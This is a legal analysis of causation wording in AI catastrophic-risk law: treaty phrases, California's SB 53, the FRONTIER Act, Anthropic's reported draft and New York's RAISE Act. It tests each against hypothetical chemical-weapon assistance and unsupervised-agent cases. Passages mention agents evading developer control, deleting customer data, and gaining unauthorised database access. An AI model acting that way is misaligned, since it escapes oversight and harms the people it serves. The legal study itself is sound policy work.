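Suppose an agreement adopted one of these phrases and extended it to private attackers and companies. Suppose also that the group in both attack cases used a chemical weapon, because otherwise the treaty clauses and the Seoul phrase would not apply.

| Wording | Assisted attack | Interchangeable models | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assist in any way" | Met, at any level of uplift | Met | Not met |
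| "Contribute significantly" | Probably met | Probably met, but compensation doubtful | Not met |
| "Meaningfully assist" | Probably met | Depends on the baseline | Not met |

Whether a model "assists in any way" does not depend on how much it raises the chance of success. An investigator needs a record of the conversation and proof that the group acted on it. A model that raised the group's chance of success from 2 in 100 to 2.8 in 100 would be treated the same as one that raised it to 5 in 100, or one that saved the group an afternoon in a library. This breadth is workable in a treaty between states because the purpose and knowledge requirements exclude innocent suppliers. If negotiators used "assist" in an agreement on AI models without those requirements, the agreement would cover any large chemical attack whose planners had used a chatbot.

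"Contribute significantly" would probably cover the assisted attack, where three of every five successes depended on the model. A tribunal could reasonably go either way on the weaker model, which accounts for fewer than one success in three. The availability of rival models does not affect whether the contribution was significant, because the help need not have been essential, but it does affect compensation. If the group would have used another chatbot, the developer's side could argue that the attack would clearly have happened anyway. "Clearly" is a high bar, since the developer's side would have to show that the group would have kept trying after a refusal and that the rival models would have answered.

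The "meaningfully assist" standard works best before a release, when testers can compare people who have the model with people who do not. A rise from 2% to 5% in the chance of an attack that kills 200 people looks meaningful, though the Seoul ministers set no figure. When models are interchangeable, the result again depends on whether the control group may use rival models. A developer would want to allow this because it would reduce the measured uplift.

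None of the three phrases covers the agent that did $1.5 billion of damage, because assisting or contributing requires someone else to be doing the harm. If the agreement contained only a ban on assistance, the injured state would have to rely on the general rules. If it also contained a duty to prevent such damage, the injured state would argue that the developer's government had breached that duty and owed full reparation under Article 31. Breach would be easier to prove than the case for compensation, since it would be enough that the government had failed to take a reasonable measure that might have helped stop the agent. To get compensation, the injured state would probably have to show that the measure would have worked. That may be possible if the agent had a faulty off switch that inspectors never tested, but it would be much harder if they had tested everything that anyone then knew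 how to test.

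## California's SB 53 and the federal bills that copy it

Unlike the treaty phrases, California's definition of "catastrophic risk" can cover an AI agent that does damage by itself, because it combines a causal verb with a list of things an AI model might do, some of which need no human wrongdoer. The definition has become the usual American wording. New York has adopted it, a US House bill repeats most of it, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 borrows from it.

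### From "more difficult" to "materially contribute"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. As introduced, it targeted models with a "hazardous capability", meaning that somebody could use the model to enable a mass-casualty weapon, or certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model. This was an uplift test whose baseline was a world without any covered model, because the bill referred to "a" covered model and not to the one under examination. In the interchangeable-models case, the developer could not have defended itself by citing its two rivals' models if those were also large enough to come under the bill.

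The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed no longer included the comparison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, summarises that version. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could "cause or materially enable" critical harms, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not object to its causal wording.

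Newsom then commissioned an expert working group, and Wiener drew on its June 2025 report to write a lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces "materially enable" with "materially contribute".

"Contribute" is a weaker verb than "enable." Someone who hands an arsonist a second box of matches contributes to the fire but doesn't enable it, and only the word "materially" might exclude that person. The weaker verb was easier to accept in SB 53 because the law's duties and penalties are limited. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Negotiators who copied the verb into an agreement with heavier duties would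 be using wording that California's legislators had accepted for a disclosure law.

### What the definition requires

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

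- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators defined "property", "deploy" and "model weight", but not "material" or "materially". Judges would have to look elsewhere, and other areas of law mostly point to a low threshold. In 1956 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a steelworker who had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. It held the employer liable because any contribution above a negligible one was material. California's standard jury instruction on the substantial factor test similarly requires more than a "remote or trivial"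 factor. But an optional sentence in that instruction adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A California judge who used the whole instruction to interpret "materially contribute" would therefore adopt the but-for test too.

Under the definition, the developer's conduct must contribute to the harm, and that conduct includes storing a model. A developer could therefore have contributed to harm caused by thieves who copied and misused its model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to relieve developers of responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's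 floor debate. The definition contains no such exception, so if attackers downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, the developer's original release could still be a material contribution.

The attacker's own choice does not break the chain of causation, though it might under the common law, because otherwise the weapons clause would rarely apply.

The size thresholds are more exact, though developers could still dispute them. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 dead and 25 badly hurt would be enough. The Assembly Committee notes that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. If such a fall made up $600 million of the unsupervised agent's $1.5 billion in losses, the remaining $900 million would be below the threshold.

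The phrase "single incident" is also undefined. An agent that stole $50,000 from each of 30,000 bank accounts over a year would take $1.5 billion, and its developer could argue that this was 30,000 incidents. Forty poisonings that each killed five people would kill as many as the assisted attack, but they would count as a single incident only under a generous reading. In an agreement limited to catastrophes, the phrase would usefully exclude the slow social harms that Kasirzadeh described. To include the 40 poisonings, negotiators could count all harm from one campaign or one defect as a single incident.

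In the weapons clause, "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not its effect. The clause would apply to expert-level answers given to a group that already includes two good chemists, even though the group might gain almost nothing from them. Simple coaching might double a beginner's chance of success without being expert-level. The clause also omits conventional weapons, so SB 53 would not apply if the group in the assisted attack used guns or ordinary explosives. The weapon in the two attack cases is therefore again chemical.

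There is a larger gap for cyberattacks. None of the three clauses would apply if criminals directed a model step by step as it wrote malicious software that did $5 billion of damage. The attack involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, people supervise the model throughout, and the model obeys its user.

The list of crimes raises another problem, because theft and murder usually require a particular state of mind. If an agent misunderstands a task and moves a bank's money to the wrong place, the same transfer by a human would be a mistake if a confused clerk made it, but theft if the person meant to steal. SB 53 does not specify which state of mind to assume for the imagined human. Lawyers could avoid this question if the agent had also evaded control, since evasion does not have to be a crime to count under the law.

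### Why legislators added the exclusions

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is already publicly available, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The Assembly Committee lists the public-information and federal-government exclusions among amendments made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of mandatory independent audits and the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The floor analysis repeats the list. Neither document links any exclusion to a particular opponent, and neither lists the software exclusion, which had a close counterpart in SB 1047.

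The governor's working group had advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and to ask whether AI models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee's analysis presents the definition as following that advice. The marginal-risk principle fits the public-information exclusion, and both it and political accommodation could explain why the exclusion is there. A judge who thought the purpose was to calm opponents might read the exclusion generously to developers, while one who thought it was to isolate the risk that AI adds would want to know what the model added.

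The software exclusion probably has little effect because the definition already requires a material contribution. It might matter if attackers built a large hacking toolkit that used a frontier model only to translate its menus.

The government exclusion would cause problems in a treaty. California could exempt the federal government's lawful acts because a state has little power over them anyway. But if each member exempted its own government's lawful activity, that member's law would determine which programmes were exempt, and a military programme that authorised a model to attack foreign infrastructure would probably qualify. The treaty could instead exempt activity that is lawful under international law, but members would then argue about what that law allows.

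### Public facts and assembled answers

The public-information exclusion applies to information that a frontier model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Under SB 53, a foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size, so the term covers every frontier model and thousands of smaller models.

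The exclusion covers only information, not actions, so publicly available instructions for breaking into power companies would not excuse the developer of an agent that broke into one. But nearly all the help a chatbot gives a weapons group is text, so a broad reading of the exclusion could leave the weapons clause covering almost nothing.

Suppose the group in the assisted attack asks the model which of a dozen published methods suits the group's equipment, then has it combine steps from four scientific papers into one procedure. After an attempt fails, the group describes what went wrong and asks why. The replies themselves are not in any library, although every fact in them is.

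A developer would argue that the information is public because the exclusion covers "information", which means facts, and legislators wrote "similar" rather than "identical". The developer would also argue that legislators added the exclusion to narrow the bill, and that a developer can search the literature for facts but cannot easily prove that nobody has ever published a comparable set of instructions.

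The opposing argument is better. "In a substantially similar form" would add nothing if only the facts mattered, and judges try to give every word some effect. The broad reading would also exclude most of what human experts do, since they too rely largely on published knowledge and are paid to choose, combine and correct it. The Assembly Committee justified the definition by contrasting a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which "can synthesize that information" and guide the user through manufacture. California judges often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and the exclusion was already in the bill when the committee wrote this one.

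On that reading, the developer would be protected if the model recited a textbook chapter but not if it diagnosed the failed attempt. The procedure combined from four papers would be harder to classify. It might be substantially similar to one of the papers if that paper already contained most of the steps, but probably not if combining them was the difficult part.

The word "accessible" favours developers more clearly. Someone must be able to get the information, but the attackers need not have been likely to find it. An unindexed dissertation in a foreign language might be enough. The final version of SB 1047 was stricter because it excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. SB 53 has no ordinary-person test, so a developer could rely on a source that only a specialist would think to look for. The help could then be decisive for the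 group in the assisted attack even though the information was public.

SB 53 excludes only the risk "from" public information. If a group receives both public and non-public information, any risk from the non-public part still counts. If 48 of 50 answers were in textbooks and the other two solved the problem that had defeated earlier groups, those two could be a material contribution by themselves.

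### A baseline that moves

Under SB 53, foundation models do not count as sources, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's would have given the same answer. Otherwise, several developers could each use the others' models as an excuse. But the statute has no rule for model output that people copy onto ordinary websites.

Suppose a user posts a model's detailed weapons advice on a forum, and the next model gives the same advice. Its developer could claim the exclusion because the forum is a public source and not a foundation model. The state could answer that the source is still the model that wrote the post. If the developer is right, one leak makes the advice count as public permanently. The state's reading requires somebody to establish who or what wrote an anonymous post, which is often impossible. Textbooks written partly with AI would cause the same dispute.

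Under the developer's reading, leaks would accumulate in the baseline from one generation of models to the next, because publication is very hard to undo. If groups without the model could read the leaked advice and their success rate rose from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100, while the rate with the model stayed at 5 in 100, the probability of causation for the assisted attack would fall from 60% to (5 − 3) / 5, or 40%. A claimant who had to show more than 50% would now lose, even though the model gave the same help as before.

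A baseline of publicly available information could also reward carelessness, because a developer's legal position would improve whenever someone published dangerous material. Under an international agreement, a single publisher in a non-member state could narrow the duties of every member. Negotiators could prevent this by counting only information that was public before a fixed date, but the agreement would then gradually come to treat ordinary public knowledge as secret. They could instead move the date forward every few years, after reviewing what had become public and how.

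American export control has an older rule for the same problem. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the government can find "foreign availability" if a non-American source supplies an item of comparable quality, the item is available in fact to the country concerned, and the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective. The control may then end, because it reduces American exporters' sales without keeping the item from that country. An exporter can start the process by submitting evidence. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress has since replaced, the president could keep a control in place for a limited time while negotiating with the supplying country to end the supply.

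Three features of the test would improve on SB 53 in a treaty. It concerns availability in fact, so an obscure dissertation would count for little. It includes quantity, which for AI might mean whether ordinary attackers can get and run the alternative. And it counts only sources outside the regulator's reach, which for a treaty would mean sources outside the member countries. If the governments of all three interchangeable models were members, the availability of one model would not excuse the others. If a non-member's developer offered an equivalent, it would count, and the members would have the same reason to negotiate with that country as the president had under the 1979 act.

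The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a different baseline in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It examined the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compared with closed models and existing technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in the future, and recommended monitoring. This baseline suited a decision about whether openness adds danger, but it would fail as a general rule for deciding which models an agreement covers, because an open model could be as dangerous as the best closed one and still show little marginal risk.

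### The FRONTIER Act and help that is "not publicly available"

The main federal bill based on SB 53 is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its verb, thresholds, single-incident requirement and three exclusions are almost the same as California's. Its weapons clause, however, refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of "expert-level assistance", and adds cyber weapons to the four kinds in SB 53.

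Because the definition adds cyber weapons, it now covers criminals who supervise a model while it writes malicious software. Dropping "expert-level" extends it to simple coaching, as long as nobody else offers that coaching to the public. But the new phrase makes public availability part of the weapons clause itself, and that clause, unlike the exclusion, doesn't rule out foundation models as a source.

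A developer could use the omission to argue that once any company releases an open-weight model that gives useful help with a chemical weapon, that help is publicly available. The weapons clause would then not cover any other model that gives no more help than the released one, even if the company that released it were beyond American jurisdiction. The developer would add that the drafters did exclude foundation models from the baseline a few lines later, and that judges usually presume such a difference to be deliberate.

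The best reply to the developer's argument comes from the same exclusion. Of the three kinds of conduct, only the weapons clause is mainly about information that a model provides. If help from other models already took a developer out of that clause, the exclusion's words "from a source other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect. Also, anyone can open an account with a commercial chatbot, so by the developer's logic its help would become publicly available on the day of its release, and the clause could never apply to it afterwards. Congress is unlikely to have intended a rule about released models that could not apply to any of them.

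A possible middle position is that a model cannot make its own help publicly available but a rival's open-weight model can. That avoids the absurdity but gives the exclusion's words no effect. The reply therefore seems the better reading of the bill as a whole, but a judge could decide otherwise. The decision would determine whether the law had any force against weapons assistance after the first bad release. Negotiators could remove the doubt by writing "assistance that is not publicly available from a source other than a foundation model".

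Even with that repair, "assistance" would raise questions that "information" does not. Because tutors and consultants sell help to the public, a developer might argue that a chemist for hire could have diagnosed the group's failed attempt. The answer would presumably depend on whether such a chemist would help a customer who was evidently making a weapon, since the public can buy lawful help with ordinary chemistry but not knowing help with mass murder.

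### Anthropic's draft and the state of the federal bills

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the California thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not on that list. The reported wording is broader than SB 53 on cyberattacks because it does not limit them to those without human supervision.

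The word "imminent" could narrow Anthropic's draft far more than the list does. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that raises attackers' chances from 2% to 5% presents a risk now, even if no attack is under way. If "imminent" in Anthropic's draft instead describes the harm, the government would need evidence that a disaster was near. It would seldom have that evidence before an attack by a group it did not know about.

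The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to order a model's suspension, and would bar every other department from suspending one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The government has recently used its existing powers to block models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and that officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, as calling the proposal "pretty reasonable", although he too considered it weaker than the House bill.

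Anthropic soon promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The News International also reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks.

None of these proposals was law by the end of November 2026. The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act was more about state law than causation. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a bill that would let states keep stricter laws, but the text was still unpublished a week later. The article also describes a competing bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department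 of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what the new majority's AI legislation will look like. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier-model rules but calls their scope and timing uncertain because the president belongs to the other party. The wording could change, though any new bill is likely to start from California's definition, as the last two did.

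### The test events under each text

All these definitions describe risks, but the test events have already happened. SB 53 connects the two by requiring developers to report harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as an incident. An investigator must therefore ask whether the risk was foreseeable before the harm occurred.

| Text | Assisted attack (chemical weapon) | Interchangeable models | Unsupervised agent |
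|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered if the help was expert-level and not already public in similar form | Same result; rival models are no excuse | Covered if the agent made a cyberattack, committed a listed crime or evaded control |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered if the help was not publicly available | Disputed, especially if a rival model is open-weight | Same as SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Not covered; a biological weapon would be, if the risk was imminent | Not covered; same exception | Covered only if the risk was imminent and the agent made a cyberattack or evaded control |

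The "materially contribute" requirement is unlikely to be the obstacle in the assisted attack. Even the weaker model, with a 29% probability of causation, would probably meet the low threshold that judges have used elsewhere. The dispute would be about the quality of the help and whether the information was public, and investigators would need the group's conversations with the model to resolve it.

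In the case of the interchangeable models, an SB 53 developer might use the optional sentence in the jury instruction to argue that the same harm would have occurred without its model. The state could reply that legislators considered other AI models when they wrote the exclusion and chose not to count them. It would be odd if another model could excuse a developer through the word "materially" when it cannot do so under the exclusion.

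All three texts have a loophole for unsupervised agents, even though these seem the easiest case. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its customers' data, and the agent deletes everything while trying to save space, causing a $1.5 billion loss. None of the texts covers this event, because the agent attacked nobody, committed none of the listed crimes and stayed within its permissions. A definition based on the damage and the lack of human instruction, without the list of crimes, would cover it. That definition would also cover ordinary software faults if an AI agent happened to be running the software, which negotiators might not want.

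A developer can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable because an agent did something nobody had predicted. This defence weakens as incidents accumulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented concerns, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### Who must show what

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so California does not have to prove that a model could contribute to a disaster before its developer has duties. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must publish a framework that describes how they define dangerous capabilities and test for them. They must then assess their own models against the law's definition of catastrophic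 risk, including its public-information exclusion, and publish a summary of the results. Ziosi describes the approach as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to disclose their evidence while public bodies check their claims.

SB 53 relies more on developers' own judgments than on checks of those judgments. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer decided that its model's weapons advice was "substantially similar" to public sources and reported no significant risk, the state would have to show that this was an unreasonable reading of a phrase that no court has yet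 interpreted. The uncertainty therefore helps the developer until a judge or the legislature clarifies the wording.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power and also require it to show more. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing within 10 days would get a decision within 30, and at the hearing the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define that phrase. In federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

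To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, renewable every 90 days. A judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and would not decide independently whether the model was dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on the market until the government persuaded a judge. If officials had good but incomplete evidence about the model in the assisted attack, the model would probably be off the market for some weeks under the House bill and still in use under Anthropic's draft.

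The House bill has a further test for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Licensed private verifiers would judge whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence both the misconduct and that it caused death or serious injury. This is the bill's only rule on compensating victims, and it is much harder for them to meet than the ordinary civil standard.

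Where the public-information test appears also affects who has the burden of proof. American courts generally expect a party that relies on an exception to show that it applies. In SB 53, public availability appears only as an exclusion, so a developer that invoked it would probably have to produce the public source. In the FRONTIER Act, it is also part of the weapons clause, so the Secretary would have to show that the help was not publicly available. Producing one document is far easier than proving that none exists. In the assisted attack, a developer under SB 53 might have to find a publication resembling the model's diagnosis of the failed attempt, while the government under the FRONTIER Act might have to search chemistry forums worldwide and report that it found no such publication.

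## New York's first RAISE Act and a strict-liability model bill

SB 53 and the federal bills built on it do not mention an attacker's choice to cause harm. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by a human attacker only if three conditions were met. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill without any such conditions. The bill would make developers of the most advanced AI models pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. But the AI model must still have "caused" the catastrophe, and judges would have to decide whether it did when a human attacker chose to inflict the harm.

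### The clause on intervening actors

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". The harm must come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime for a human. If an "intervening human actor" inflicts the harm, it does not count as a result of the developer's activities unless:

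- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them;
- it could reasonably have been prevented or mitigated through alternative design, security measures or safety protocols.

The RAISE Act began with an uplift test. The version that Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have held a developer responsible for an attacker's harm if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to inflict that harm. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an article by a firm that tracks state legislation, says Bores was inspired by California's SB 1047, which had started with a similar test. Because "easier" and "more likely" were alternatives, a model that saved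 a competent group months of work could have met the test without improving the group's chance of success.

Testers can measure whether a model makes success more likely. The three later conditions come from negligence law, and someone would have to argue them before a judge.

### What "substantial factor" means

The first condition is the hardest to interpret, because American lawyers have used its central phrase, "substantial factor," in at least two ways. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, negligent conduct was not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it, except where each cause was enough alone, as with the two merging fires. This reading is close to the but-for test. *Change of Course*, a note by the law firm Clausen Miller, likewise says that in ordinary cases today a "substantial factor" must still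 be a but-for cause.

The other meaning concerns risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Putting the `but for' Back into Concurrent Causation*, confused case law and jury instructions often reduced the test to whether the defendant had created a "substantial" risk factor for the plaintiff's disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* likewise describes how lawyers came to confuse the fire cases with toxic-exposure cases.

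The two meanings give different results for the weaker model in the assisted attack. It raises the group's chance of success by 40%, which many jurors would call substantial. But it accounts for only 29% of the successes, so a successful attack would probably have succeeded without it.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts dropped the phrase "substantial factor" in 2010. Its drafters separated two questions that the phrase had combined: whether the conduct was a cause at all, and how far liability for it should extend. For the first question, they used the but-for test, with a special rule for cases in which several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Massachusetts followed in 2021, when its Supreme Judicial Court decided *Doull v. Foster*, a medical malpractice case, and adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Creedon and Gazda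 (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, note that the court kept the older test for toxic torts, where the but-for test is often hardest to satisfy.

Under New York's standard jury instruction, jurors still decide whether an act had such an effect in producing the injury that reasonable people would regard it as a cause. The RAISE Act's wording would therefore have been familiar to a New York jury, but two juries could have reached different conclusions from the same uplift figures.

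### Burrage and the problem of small contributions

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained why it distrusts such wording. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died the next day with several drugs in his body. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" a drug that the defendant distributed. Neither medical expert could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though one said his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage got 20 years.

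The Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion compared two baseball games. If a team wins 1 to 0, everyone agrees that the victory resulted from its one home run. If it wins 5 to 2, nobody says the victory resulted from an early home run, although that run contributed. "Results from" therefore means but-for causation unless the statute indicates otherwise.

The prosecutors argued that a drug need only contribute to the mixture that killed the victim, but conceded that some contributions would be too small to count. Scalia asked whether making death 50 percent more likely would be enough, or 15, or five, and answered "Who knows." An AI developer could ask the same about "substantial" and "material". A trial might show that a model made success 40 percent more likely, but a judge could not tell from either word whether 40 percent is enough.

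*Burrage* would not have settled the meaning of the first RAISE Act. It was a criminal case, and judges resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, whereas New York's attorney general would have sought civil penalties under the Act. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result in *Burrage*, added that the same words need not have the same scope in every law.

The opinion helps the states that now use "materially contribute". Scalia wrote that Congress could have used "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test than but-for causation. A developer arguing that California's jury instruction brings the but-for test back into SB 53 would have to explain why legislators chose nearly the same words Scalia gave as the alternative.

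*Burrage* left open how to treat several independently sufficient causes, but mentioned a textbook rule that might suit the interchangeable models. Under that rule, if several parties' combined conduct is a but-for cause, and applying the but-for test to each party separately would excuse them all, each party's conduct is a cause. None of the three developers could therefore excuse itself by pointing to the other two. However, the rule might also cover the two developers whose models the attackers never opened, because their releases are part of the combined conduct. The textbook reported in 1984 that no judicial opinion had approved the rule.

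### Foreseeable and preventable

The second condition required the attacker's conduct to be foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Foreseeability alone would have been easy to show, because the Act required every large developer to test whether its model could be misused, and a developer could hardly claim that misuse had never occurred to it. The word "probable" made the condition harder to meet.

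Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a mass poisoning, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding with the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five groups it is 23%. A success would therefore be probable with 20 groups but not with five, although the model and the developer's conduct are the same. Nobody knows how many such groups exist. A judge might avoid the problem by asking only whether someone would probably misuse the model, which is close to certain for a popular chatbot.

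American tort law already had a broader rule. Under the Restatement (Second), a third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. A landlord who leaves a lobby unlocked in a building with frequent robberies cannot use the robber's free choice as a defense. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that released a model without safeguards against helping poisoners, since the purpose of those safeguards is to prevent poisonings.

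The third condition is unclear about what must have been preventable. Grammatically it is the attacker's conduct, but people normally speak of mitigating a harm. The difference matters most for the interchangeable models. Better safeguards could have prevented the group from misusing this developer's model but not the killings, because the group would have turned to a rival's model. If the condition concerns misuse, the developer can be responsible, but if it concerns the harm, all three developers again avoid responsibility.

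Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Withholding the weights may be the only effective prevention. The attorney general could have called that a security measure, and a developer would have replied that the law required a safer way of releasing the model but did not require withholding it.

### Who would have had to prove the three conditions

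The Act did not assign the burden of proof, but its wording suggests that the state would carry most of it. A defendant would have to show that a human attacker inflicted the harm, which is usually obvious. The state would normally have to establish the three conditions, because they come after "unless", as exceptions to that protection. They are also part of the definition of critical harm, which the state would have to prove in any case. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* puts the clause under the heading "Legal defense", which might suggest instead that the developer carries the burden.

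The attorney general would therefore probably have had to prove all three. For the first, the state would have needed evidence of what the group could have done without the model. The developer's test records would have helped with the second, since the Act required the developer to keep them while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. For the third, the state would have needed an expert who could name a workable safeguard, and a rival model's refusal of the same requests would have been good evidence.

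*Burrage* describes a 1989 employment case in which the Supreme Court split the burden of proof. The worker had to show only that discrimination was a "motivating" or "substantial" factor in the employer's decision, and the employer then had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. An AI agreement could similarly require an investigator to show that the attackers had received and used substantial help, and then require the developer to show that the attackers would have succeeded without it. The developer would sometimes lose because nobody could know whether they would have, but only after the investigator had proved a real connection to the attack.

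The state could also have acted before any attack, because the Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general would then have had to apply the three conditions to an attack that had not happened. There would be no evidence yet about a particular group's abilities, so the attorney general would have had to rely mainly on studies of typical users.

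### What the March 2026 amendment changed

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law and reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with it or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and Bores then reached a compromise. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley Rein reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

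The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the first article, including the clause on intervening actors, and adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Investigators no longer have to show that an attack was a probable consequence of a release or that a safeguard would have prevented it. The threshold falls from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The definition now covers a model that evades its developer's control even if it commits no crime, provided the harm is large enough.

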